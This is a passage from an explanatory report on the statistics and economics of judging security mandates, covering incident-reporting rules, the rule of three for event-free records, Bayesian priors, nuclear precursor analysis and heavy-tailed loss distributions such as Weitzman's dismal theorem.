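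The cost estimates support the request for clearer definitions, since most of industry's expense comes from reading and interpreting the rule. They give less support to the complaint about minor incidents, because a report takes about three hours and costs roughly $260 to complete. Many reports of minor incidents would mainly burden the government's analysts. Covering fewer companies would save industry money, but CISA believes it would not greatly reduce the government's costs unless it also cut the number of reports so far that the rule no longer served its purpose.

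The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026. A lapse in the department's funding delayed public meetings until June, when more than 1,200 people took part, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). The agency sent a final version to OIRA for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) says the final terms were unknown. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The cost figures above describe the 2024 proposal, so they may not match the final rule.

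### How reporting could pay for itself

A company's report of a cyberattack is useful when officials learn from it which software flaw the attackers used and warn other companies, which then fix the flaw before the attackers reach them. The report comes too late to protect the company that sends it from that attack.

Some evidence supports the last step. Bitsight, a security ratings company, found that organisations were about 4.7 times as likely to fix a flaw quickly if CISA had issued an alert about it. CISA uses this finding to support its case. However, alerts tend to concern the most dangerous flaws, which companies might have fixed quickly anyway. The finding also doesn't show how many attacks the faster repairs prevented.

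Incident reports can also be worth their cost if they improve decisions about other rules. Suppose officials are considering a security mandate that costs $100 million a year and would halve expected losses from incidents that cost $20 million each. The mandate would break even at 10 incidents a year. Officials think the rate is equally likely to be 4 or 20. The mandate would lose $60 million a year at 4 incidents and gain $100 million at 20. The average gain is $20 million a year, so without better information they should adopt it.

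Now suppose a reporting system reveals the true rate before officials decide. They would adopt the mandate only if the rate were 20, gaining $100 million half of the time and nothing otherwise. Their average gain would be $50 million, so the information is worth $30 million a year. If the possible rates were 12 and 20, they would adopt the mandate either way, and the information would be worth nothing for this decision. Incident data has this kind of value only when it could change what officials do.

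The same reports could help estimate R, since the law requires the agency to study which defences worked and which failed. They would help least with catastrophes. From fifteen thousand reports a year, the agency would soon learn how often ordinary ransomware attacks occur, but an event that happens once in 50 years would probably not appear in them for decades.

### Why the recorded count can mislead

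A new reporting duty changes the number of incidents officials hear about, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur in a year and victims report 10% of them, so officials record 100. A new law raises the reporting rate to 60%, and the warnings that follow cut the true number of incidents to 700. Officials then record 420 incidents, more than four times as many as before, even though the true number has fallen by 30%.

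An analyst who took both counts at face value would conclude that the law had failed and would underestimate λ for the years before it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) similarly warns that disclosure laws have changed which breaches companies announce and how quickly, so data from before and after a law are not comparable. To correct for this, analysts need to estimate the reporting rate from an independent source, such as insurance claims or audits of a random sample of companies.

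Mandatory reporting can also miss a large share of incidents. UK regulations have required operators of essential services to report serious disruptions since 2018. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, used freedom of information requests to collect the reports for 2024 and found 30 that concerned cybersecurity. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, recorded 89 significant or highly significant incidents in the year to August 2024. The two counts show that the mandatory reports cover only some of the incidents the government knows about. The difference of 59 is not the number of missing reports, because the centre's count covers a different period and more kinds of organisation.

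The legal definition explains some of the difference. The UK duty applies when an incident seriously interrupts a service, so a spy who copies data without disrupting anything may never trigger it. All five reportable cyberattacks on health care in England were ransomware. Ali and Hicks also examined CISA advisories from 2024, in which 36% of attacks involved espionage. These advisories cover attacks that officials chose to publicise, so they are not a representative sample either.

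### Measured effects of cybersecurity mandates

There is little evidence on whether such mandates reduce incidents. The best-known estimate concerns laws that require companies to tell customers when their data has been stolen. US states adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states before and after adoption. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made this comparison in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, using Federal Trade Commission data from 2002 to 2009, and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

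This is one of the few direct estimates of R for any security mandate, but it doesn't transfer easily to ports or CIRCIA. Breach laws require companies to warn customers, who can cancel a card or watch their accounts. Under CIRCIA, companies would report to a government agency, which would then have to warn other potential victims. The identity theft data also come from consumers' reports, so those counts are incomplete too.

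Breach laws are supposed to work partly by making companies invest in security for fear of losing customers if they have to disclose a breach. Later research questions this. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested the idea on Home Depot, a US hardware chain from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014, using debit card sales at 302 stores over 20 weeks, beginning nine weeks before the news broke.

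Hydari and colleagues compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 stores that did not. Angry customers could easily switch only if a Lowe's was nearby. The differences in sales and customer visits between the two groups hardly changed after the disclosure. They conclude that breach laws may be ineffective because the laws' main mechanism, customers leaving a breached company, seems to be missing.

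The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The estimated effect on sales was zero, but the margin of error included a fall of about 16%. The estimate for visits was more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. A comparison between stores would also miss any customers who cut back equally at both kinds of store. In another study that Hydari and colleagues cite, customers of a different retailer spent less after a breach, though the effect faded. None of this measures whether companies improved their security or suffered fewer attacks.

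Studies of security spending face a similar problem. Hydari and colleagues describe a study by Li and others that found IT security spending was associated with fewer breaches at less digitalised organisations but more at highly digitalised ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the spending attracts skilled hackers. Another possible explanation is that better security teams detect breaches that other organisations miss.

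### How much would a firm spend on its own?

A mandate adds protection only if companies would otherwise spend too little. In 2002, University of Maryland economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of how much a firm should spend on security. The model counts only the firm's own expected annual loss, λL. Each additional dollar of security spending reduces that loss by less than the one before, so the firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces it by exactly one dollar.

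Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of security measures, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss. A firm that expects to lose $10 million a year should therefore spend at most $3.7 million, even if spending more would reduce its risk further.

The result follows from a condition that both families meet: each further dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Let z be the amount spent, s the share of the risk that remains, and h the proportion of the remaining risk that the last dollar removes. At the best level of spending, the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, so

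h × s × λL = 1.

Because every earlier dollar removed at least the proportion h, total spending can't exceed ln(1/s)/h, where ln is the natural logarithm. Replacing 1/h with s × λL gives

z ≤ λL × s × ln(1/s).

The quantity s × ln(1/s) is largest when s = 1/e, and its value there is also 1/e.

The 37% is an upper limit on spending, not a recommended budget. A firm can remove most of its risk for much less when security is very cheap, and it should spend nothing when security is very expensive.

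The 37% ceiling also does not hold when security comes in large, indivisible pieces. If a $9 million system would eliminate a firm's entire $10 million expected loss, and anything less would be useless, the firm should spend 90% of its expected loss. Jan Willemson published counterexamples to a general 37% rule in 2006. The model also assumes that the firm knows its expected loss and that attackers do not respond to its defences.

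A mandate can cost more than the ceiling and still break even. For example, a mandate that costs half of the expected loss passes the break-even test if it removes more than half of the risk. Where the model's condition holds, though, a cheaper version would produce a larger net benefit.

### Losses that fall on other people

The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model counts only its own losses, but a cyberattack can also harm others. When attackers shut down a major US fuel pipeline for six days in 2021, the operator lost money, petrol prices in the affected areas rose by about four cents a gallon, some filling stations closed and airlines added refuelling stops. Some of the extra money drivers paid went to other fuel sellers, so not all of the price rise was a loss to society. The Coast Guard relies on the Council of Economic Advisers' argument that firms underinvest in cybersecurity because they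 don't bear all the losses from an attack.

The effect on spending can be large. Suppose a firm expects to lose $10 million a year, and its customers and suppliers another $30 million, from the same attacks. The table assumes that each additional dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, as in one of Gordon and Loeb's two families.

| Cost of removing 63% of the remaining risk | Best spending for the firm | Best spending counting all losses |
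|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2.3 million | $3.7 million |
| $3.7 million | $3.7 million | $8.8 million |
| $8 million | $1.8 million | $12.9 million |
| $12 million | Nothing | $14.4 million |

A firm that protects only itself also protects other people almost as well as they would wish when security is cheap, but it spends much too little when security is expensive. In the third row, the best spending for society is more than the firm's entire expected loss, so advice about its own interests would not persuade the firm to spend that much.

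A mandate could require the firm to spend the difference. In the third row, the firm would voluntarily spend $1.8 million, and it and others would still face $32 million in expected losses. Requiring it to spend another $11.1 million would cut those losses to $8 million, so R would be 75% and R* 35%. Shareholders would be worse off, because their share of expected losses would fall by only $6 million.

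Estimates based on the firm's own finances would miss most of this benefit. Researchers often estimate the cost of a breach from the fall in the victim's share price when it announces the breach. As *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* points out, that method measures what investors expect the company to lose. It also excludes companies without traded shares and breaches that nobody announces. In the third row, customers and suppliers bear $24 million of the $32 million in losses that remain after the firm's voluntary spending. Counting only the firm's own $8 million would raise R* from 35% to 139%.

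## What a record without catastrophes can show

Security analysts often have no catastrophes to count, but a record without incidents is still evidence against high incident rates. Statisticians can calculate how high a rate must be for the record to make it implausible.

### The rule of three

Suppose catastrophic incidents happen independently of one another at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance of one on any given day is about λ/365, so the chance of T years without any is (1 − λ/365)^(365T), which is very close to e^(−λT). If a country faces one catastrophe every ten years on average, it has an e^(−2), or 14%, chance of going twenty years without one.

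By convention, statisticians rule out a rate if it would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. Setting exp(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that survives, the 95% upper limit:

λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

Twenty years without an incident therefore rule out rates above 0.15 a year, or about one incident every seven years, but not lower rates. For the hypothetical $100 million mandate, a rate of 0.15 gives an R* of 13%, and lower rates give a higher R*. The mandate must therefore remove at least 13% of the risk to break even, but the record doesn't show whether the true requirement is 20% or 200%.

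By the same formula, it takes about 3/λ* clean years to show that incidents are rarer than the break-even rate λ*. If λ* is 2% a year, that is 150 years. If the invented mandate removes half of the risk, λ* is 4% a year and the wait is 75 years. A clean record can only count against a mandate, because it can never show that incidents are more common than λ*.

Doctors call this result the rule of three and count patients instead of years. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons to remember it when they read about operations with no complications. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The upper limit on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%. That is twelve times the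 known risk of the old agent, so the trial can't show that the new agent is safer.

With very few trials, 3/n is too high, so analysts need the exact calculation. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke up on its tenth in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says that the earlier successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

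### From an upper limit to an estimate

A break-even calculation needs a single value for λ, and the observed frequency of zero can't be used as that value. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics and turned to Bayesian methods. These start with a prior, a probability distribution describing the analyst's beliefs about the rate before seeing the record.

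A convenient prior for a yearly rate is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ). The analyst can think of a as a number of incidents already seen and b as the number of years it took to see them. After T clean years, the analyst multiplies the prior by exp(−λT). The result is another gamma distribution with the same a, but with b + T in place of b. Its mean is

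a/(b + T).

An analyst who wants the estimate to depend mainly on the record will look for a prior that carries little information. Two common choices both set b to zero. The flat prior (a = 1) treats all rates as equally likely in advance. With the Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5), analysts reach the same conclusions whether they work with the yearly rate or the average interval between incidents. After twenty years without an incident, the mean rate is 1/20 = 0.05 per year with the flat prior and 0.5/20 = 0.025 with the Jeffreys prior.

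Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest another estimate in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. For n trials without an event, it is 2/(5n), which approximates the value that minimises the largest expected error. The table applies each method to the invented mandate and twenty years without a catastrophe. The last row counts each year as one trial.

| Method | Yearly rate | Critical risk reduction (R*) |
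|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper limit) | 0.15 | 13% |
| Flat prior (mean) | 0.05 | 40% |
| Jeffreys prior (mean) | 0.025 | 80% |
| Quigley and colleagues' formula | 0.02 | 100% |

Switching between two standard priors doubles or halves R*, although the analyst has learned nothing new about attackers. A small enough value of a would bring the mean rate arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the contrast agent example and concluded that such priors are not really uninformative when the count is zero. They are also unrealistic, since the standard ones for a probability give even odds that more than half of all patients will react badly.

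In a break-even calculation, an official who cares about average results should use the mean of λ, because the yearly benefit, RλL, rises in proportion to λ. An official worried about underestimating attacks might use the upper limit instead, but this favors the mandate because it makes R* as low as the record allows.

An upper limit can be misleading, as Winkler and colleagues learned when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. Hers was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negative results, so the rule of three gave an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate. With this "conservative" figure and a disease rate of one baby in 250,000, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she was ill. The mean false-positive rate, based on the record and medical experts' advice, was 1 in 14,000, which raised the chance to 5.3%, almost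 three times as high.

### Testing whether a mandate worked

Suppose catastrophes had been happening once every ten years on average and a mandate halved the rate. A decade without a catastrophe would give the mandate's supporters only weak evidence that it worked, because the chance of such a decade is 61% at the halved rate and 37% at the old rate. Thirty years without a catastrophe would rule out the old rate, but the chance of that is only 22% even at the halved rate, so this test would usually miss a mandate that worked.

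These figures also hold only if officials know the rate of catastrophes before the mandate. If none occurred in those years either, the record cannot show a decline.

Quigley and colleagues think their formula can help with such comparisons. One of their examples is a hospital that changed its treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Nationally, one case in 100 ended in a preventable death. The hospital had no preventable deaths in its first 50 cases after the change. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, which is above the national rate and so doesn't show an improvement. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they take to suggest that the change reduced the risk.

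The 0.8% estimate may be reasonable, but it is poor evidence that the hospital's risk has fallen. If the risk had stayed at 1%, the hospital would still have had a 61% chance of no preventable deaths in 50 cases. Whenever that happened, the formula would have shown an improvement, because 0.8% is below 1%.

Quigley and colleagues point out that an analyst who multiplies the upper limit for the attack rate by an upper limit for the loss gets a figure far more pessimistic than either limit alone.

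### Undetected incidents and changing threats

The limit of 3/T assumes that officials would notice every incident. If they notice only a share d, the recorded incidents occur at a rate of dλ, and the upper limit on the true rate becomes

3/(dT).

After twenty years without a recorded incident, the upper limit on the true rate is 0.3 incidents a year if officials notice half of all incidents, and 1.5 if they notice a tenth. Missed incidents are a minor concern for bombings, but a thief who copies secret files may leave the originals in place, so the theft can go unnoticed. Victims can also stay silent, and Casper and colleagues complain that AI developers disclose information selectively.

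Officials seldom know d, and this uncertainty weakens the limit further. Suppose they think d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The correct limit is then about 1.15, much higher than the 0.3 they would get by using the average d of 0.5. At a rate of 1.15, twenty years would almost certainly produce a detection if d were 0.9, but there would be a 10% chance of no detections if d were 0.1.

A measure already in force has a similar effect, because incidents get past it at a rate of (1 − R)λ, which makes the limit on λ 3/((1 − R)T). For example, if air marshals remove 10% of the remaining risk, as Stewart and Mueller assume, they break even at 0.24 successful attacks a year, and about 14 clean years would rule that rate out. No hijacker has crashed an airliner in the United States in the 25 years since September 2001, so on that assumption marshals are not worth their cost. If they remove 25%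 of the risk, the break-even rate falls to 0.096, and ruling it out takes about 42 clean years. If they deter every capable hijacker, no number of clean years could rule out any rate.

The assumption of a constant rate may also fail. If the rate changes, a clean record limits the sum of the yearly rates to about 3 but does not show how that sum is spread over time. Suppose the threat doubles every five years. Most of the sum then comes from recent years, so after twenty clean years today's rate could be as high as 0.44, almost three times the limit for a constant rate, and it would reach 0.89 in another five years. Older records would barely help, because the threat was so small then that clean years were likely anyway. Even an endless clean record would only lower the limit on today's rate to 0.42.

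The rate of attacks can change suddenly when attackers learn. Suppose nobody can carry out a certain attack until some group works out how, and it then happens every other year. Twenty years without the attack suggest that no group has worked it out yet, or that one did so only recently. They are not evidence that attacks would stay rare once a group succeeded.

### Near misses in nuclear safety

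Analysts can learn more from a record without catastrophes if they also study the events that nearly became catastrophes. The most developed example is the Accident Sequence Precursor programme of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A precursor is a fault or event that brings a plant closer to reactor core damage. The programme's first major report, in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Its main aim was to measure risk across all operating plants, much as λ covers a whole country.

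For each event, analysts take what went wrong as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safety systems would have failed too. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls this the conditional core damage probability. For equipment that was temporarily out of order, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage. The threshold for such a fault is an increase of one in a million.

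Plant operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) says that analysts screened out 141, studied the other 24 and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection. One of the ten was a loss of outside power at a Texas reactor in July, after which the chance of core damage was about four in a million.

Adding up these probabilities gives a rough estimate of how many accidents to expect. The programme found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, each with a probability of at least one in 10,000, made up about 65% of the summed probability. If both only just reached that level, the sum for all 74 would be about 0.0003 accidents in ten years. Ten years without core damage would rule out only rates above 0.3 a year. Even if the two events were several times as dangerous, the rate estimated from precursors would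 be far below that limit.

However, the precision comes from the plant models, and too few core damage accidents have occurred to check them. The estimate leaves out any accident path missing from the models. The total is also unstable because two events account for most of it, and one more event of that size would raise it by about a third.

Trends are hard to detect even when there are precursors to count. Hunter found no statistically significant trend in the total risk and takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that safety programmes are working. But Hunter also found no significant trend in precursors involving emergency diesel generators, although there were 16 in the last three years of the period, equalling the programme's highest three-year count. Because the test couldn't confirm that rise, the lack of a significant trend in total risk is weak evidence that the risk is flat.

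The method is harder to apply to security. A pump's failure is not timed for when its backup is out for repair, but an attacker may well choose that moment. Suppose a country records 20 serious intrusions into port computer systems in ten years, and analysts think each had a 5% chance of becoming a catastrophe. The estimate is then one catastrophe per decade, or λ = 0.1 per year. Chance variation in the count of 20 might move the estimate by a fifth or so, but the 5% could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Analysts must also leave out near misses that other defences would have stopped anyway, such as the plots that British police disrupted.

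### Pooling records

Combining the records of similar countries also gives more data. Ten countries with twenty clean years each have 200 clean years in total, which lowers the upper limit for each country from 0.15 to 0.015 a year. This assumes that all ten face the same rate and that their luck is independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold if the same few groups choose their targets from among the ten, since one lull in those groups' activity could then explain all ten clean records.

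Analysts can relax the first assumption by moving each place's estimate only part of the way towards the group average. Researchers who tried this on equipment failures at nuclear plants found that it was more accurate overall than estimating each plant separately, but it made the estimates for some plants worse. It could badly underestimate failure rates at plants where they were unusually high, because it pulled those estimates down towards the average. The same error at an unusually attractive target would make a mandate there look less worthwhile than it is.

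Analysts can also build the prior from a similar case. For the new contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues set the prior mean at the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the mean fell to 0.022% and the upper limit to 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three.

Most of that precision comes from the prior. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients. The mean nevertheless fell by a factor of seven because the chosen prior put most of its weight on risks very close to zero. When Winkler and colleagues made the prior stronger or weaker while keeping its mean the same, the upper limit varied substantially, though it never went above 0.4%.

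### Expert judgement

When no similar case exists, analysts can ask experts for the prior, as Risk Management Solutions did for its terrorism model. Winkler and colleagues find it fairly easy to get an average and one or two percentiles, such as a rate that the expert is 95% sure the true rate does not exceed, and then fit a distribution to the answers. In Casey's case, they consulted medical experts and settled on a prior equivalent to one false positive in 1,000 tests, which the 13,000 real results then outweighed.

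With only a few clean years, the experts' confidence can matter as much as their best guess. Suppose two panels both put the average rate of catastrophes at 0.1 a year, but the first is less sure. It gives a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.38, while the second gives the same chance that it is below 0.18. Gamma priors with a = 0.5 and b = 5 for the first panel, and a = 5 and b = 50 for the second, represent these views. After twenty clean years, the first panel's mean rate drops to 0.02 and the second's only to 0.07. For the invented mandate, R* is then 100% with the first panel and 28% with the second. Overconfident experts could therefore keep a mandate looking worthwhile long after a clean record should have cast doubt on it.

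Analysts can test experts for overconfidence by asking questions whose answers are already known, then give more weight to those who do well. It is much harder to show that someone who judges common events well can also judge catastrophes. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject estimates of the risk from highly advanced AI because there are "no past data to calibrate our predictions". This is a strong objection to treating one expert's number as a measurement, but a weaker one to checking whether the case for a mandate holds under every estimate in a range given by experts.

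### Pricing imagined disasters

Experts asked for an overall rate may think mainly of disasters that have already happened. One remedy is to give them a detailed scenario. In 2024, a US Treasury programme that backs terrorism insurance asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that has never happened in any city, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium. The programme specified a street corner in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, 100 pounds of explosive, 15,000 curies of caesium, and the speed and direction of the wind.

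*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making such exercises routine for frontier AI. One team would write scenarios, such as an attacker using AI to design a nerve agent and spreading it on New York subway trains. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate each scenario's probability and loss. An agency would combine the results, publish an updated risk estimate and commission the next scenario. Over time, the process would produce at least rough estimates of probability and loss for events that nobody had previously imagined.

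Carpenter and colleagues argue that this would counter the habit of assuming that the worst past disaster is the worst possible one. They also expect it to curb excessive pessimism, because some alarming stories look implausible once someone has to write out every step. In their mathematical model, the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than observed history alone. Testing that result in practice would require enough real catastrophes to compare with the underwriters' prices.

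A detailed scenario, such as a bomb at one exact corner at one exact time, has a probability of practically zero, so underwriters have to price a range of similar attacks and decide how wide that range is. Adding the probabilities of several scenarios counts some attacks twice if the scenarios overlap, and gives too low a total if there are gaps between them.

The Treasury avoids this difficulty in its request by asking insurers for losses, not probabilities, so their answers can improve an estimate of L but not of λ.

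## When a few extreme losses dominate the average

When losses are heavy-tailed, the average loss in past incidents usually falls short of L, because most records contain too few very large losses. The size of the shortfall depends on how heavy the tail is.

### The Pareto distribution

The simplest model of such losses is the Pareto distribution, also known as a power law. It has two parameters, the smallest loss m and the tail exponent α (alpha). The chance that an incident costs more than some amount x is

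(m/x)^α.

A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the average loss is

L = αm/(α − 1),

and incidents that cost more than x account for a share (m/x)^(α − 1) of the expected loss.

Suppose α is 1.1. The average loss is then 11m, although half of all incidents cost less than 1.9m. Losses above 100m make up about 0.6% of incidents but account for about 63% of the expected loss. A sample of 50 incidents has a 73% chance (0.9937^50) of containing none of these losses. The average in such a sample would be about 4.1m, so R* would be 2.7 times too high.

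For the invented $100 million mandate, an average loss of $5 billion implies that m is about $455 million. A record with no losses above $45 billion would suggest an average of about $1.9 billion, and R* would appear to be 54% instead of the correct 20%. A sample can also overstate the average, since one loss of 1,000m in a sample of 50 adds 20m to it.

### Incident counts and expected loss

Mandates often work better against ordinary attackers than against the most capable ones. Suppose a rule on passwords and software updates halves the number of incidents that cost less than 100m but does not affect larger ones. The total number of incidents falls by almost half, but the expected loss falls by only 18%, because the smaller incidents account for 37% of it.

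For the invented mandate, an 18% reduction in risk is worth about $92 million a year, less than its $100 million cost. An analyst who assumed that risk fell by the same percentage as the number of incidents would value the mandate at nearly $250 million a year. Another rule that halved only the number of incidents with losses above $100 million would save about $158 million a year, although it would reduce the total number of incidents by just 0.3%, too little to notice in the statistics.

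For this reason R is a share of expected loss, not of incidents. Evaluations usually count incidents because they are easier to observe. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, for example, attributed a 6.1% fall in reported identity theft to breach disclosure laws. The laws' effect on losses could be larger or smaller.

### Infinite averages and loss caps

The average becomes very sensitive to the exponent as α approaches 1.

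| Tail exponent (α) | Average loss | Share of expected loss from incidents above 100m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2m | 1% |
| 1.5 | 3m | 10% |
| 1.1 | 11m | 63% |
| 1.05 | 21m | 79% |
| 1.01 | 101m | 95% |
| 1 or less | Infinite | Undefined |

With 50 incidents, the standard error of an estimated exponent of 1.1 is about 0.16. Two standard errors either way gives a range of about 0.8 to 1.4, so the average could be anything from 3.5m to infinity. An analyst would need nearly 500 incidents to distinguish 1.1 from 1 by the same standard.

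When the average loss is infinite, so is λL, and the break-even threshold R* = C/(λL) is zero. Any mandate that removes a fixed share of the whole risk then passes, whatever it costs. A mandate that affects only losses below some size still has a finite benefit, but dividing that benefit by λL gives an R of zero as well. Comparing R with R* therefore can't show whether such a mandate is worth its cost, and the analyst has to compare the benefit with the cost in dollars.

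The usual remedy is to limit the losses in the model. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, a 2024 paper, mentions cutting the distribution off at some level or giving it a thinner tail for very large losses. The table below uses a simple cap and counts every loss above the cap as equal to it.

| Cap on the largest loss | Average, α = 1.1 | Average, α = 1 | Average, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
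| 100m | 4.7m | 5.6m | 10.9m |
| 10,000m | 7.0m | 10.2m | 50.5m |
| 1,000,000m | 8.5m | 14.8m | 208m |
| None | 11m | Infinite | Infinite |

Every cap gives a finite answer, but the answer depends on the cap. If α is 0.7, raising the cap from 10,000m to 1,000,000m cuts R* by about three-quarters. If α is 1.1, it cuts R* by only 17%. The cap therefore needs a justification from outside the loss data, which is sometimes obvious. For instance, researchers have fitted infinite-mean distributions to pandemic deaths, but a pandemic can't kill more people than are alive.

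### Exponents for cyber losses and terrorism

Published estimates of the tail exponent for cyber losses are mostly below 1. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of people whose personal data each breach exposed, and the figure was the same across types and sizes of organisation. With an exponent that low, total losses grow faster than the number of breaches, and doubling the period multiplies losses by about 2.7.

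Maillart and Sornette counted stolen identities, whose number may not be proportional to the money lost, but studies of monetary losses have reached similar results. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a survey, reports exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses from work by Eling, Wirfs and Schnell. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined cyber losses between 2008 and 2020 and found exponents below 1 across business sectors, which it describes as a possible threat to the insurability of cyber risk.

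These estimates are good evidence that the average of past cyber losses is an unreliable guide to L, but much weaker evidence that L is infinite. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest possible breach depends on the size of the organisation, which amounts to a cap. Bank losses from fraud, errors and similar causes also show how uncertain such estimates can be. According to the 2024 survey, Moscadelli found exponents between 0.7 and 1.2 for eight lines of banking business. Six were below 1, but only two significantly so.

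Deaths and injuries from terrorism have a somewhat thinner tail. Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, cite an estimate equivalent to a tail exponent of 1.4, plus or minus 0.2, for attacks with a severity of at least 10. They report it as 2.4 because they describe the probability of an exact number of casualties rather than the probability of exceeding that number. With an exponent of 1.4, the average severity of these attacks is 35. With 1.6 it is about 27, and with 1.2 it is about 60.

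*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, an earlier analysis of attacks worldwide since 1968, found that the largest attacks fit the same pattern as the smaller ones. If that is right, analysts can use common attacks to estimate how often rare ones occur, but the estimate depends on which distribution they choose. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) found that a power law was plausible, but so were other distributions. It put the chance that explosive attacks would have produced an event as large as 11 September 2001 at 37%.

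According to a published discussion of their paper (2014), the power law departs from the data for the 40 to 50 deadliest explosive attacks, which matter most. Fitting those attacks separately reduced the figure from 37% to about 4%. By the discussion's own account, 40 to 50 attacks may be too few to estimate the tail, so the lower figure isn't clearly better. A break-even analysis that relied on either figure could be wrong by a factor of nine.

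### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Choosing a cap is hardest when the worst outcome is the collapse of civilisation. The economist Martin Weitzman studied this case in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He calculated how much consumption people would give up today for one extra unit guaranteed to arrive in about two centuries.

People in his model are risk-averse, so an extra unit of consumption is worth more to them when they are poor. If future consumption follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and everyone knows how wide the curve is, the probability of worse disasters falls fast enough to keep the average value of an extra unit finite. But people have to estimate the width from limited past evidence. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the bell curve into a distribution with a power-law tail. In this tail, the probability of a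 disaster shrinks more slowly than the value of an extra unit grows, so the average is infinite, however many past observations people have.

Weitzman thought the amount worth paying to avoid a catastrophe should be finite, so he set a minimum level of consumption, based on a figure like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. His "dismal theorem" states that the amount grows without limit as that value rises. If the value is 1,000 times a person's consumption, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If it is 100 times consumption, they would give up 33%. Weitzman doubted that anyone could estimate the value to better than a factor of ten.

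Weitzman's theorem is not relevant to most security mandates. He accepts that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works when a risk threatens only a small part of what people own, because that limits the loss. An attack on a concert hall or a port terminal can be terrible, but it does not threaten all of society's consumption. The theorem becomes relevant when an incident could plausibly lead to something like nuclear war or a global pandemic.

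### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate policy, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) develops his argument and distinguishes cases where extreme events matter from cases where they overwhelm the analysis.

His example is a rule on how far from a fault line people may build. Officials first plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the best distance eventually levels off, the analysis still works, though the extreme events may matter a great deal. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best policy. An analyst can run the same test on a break-even calculation by raising the loss cap. When α is 1.1, R* levels off as the cap rises, but when α is 0.7 it keeps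 falling towards zero.

Nordhaus objects that the theorem assumes people find near-zero consumption infinitely bad. People with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. He thinks it is more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is heavy enough. In a simpler version of the model, the value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite only if a standard measure of risk aversion exceeds the Pareto exponent for falls in consumption by more than 1. Using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated this exponent at about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the sample. At an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, compared with the 2 that Weitzman had used, and Nordhaus considers that higher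 than people normally show.

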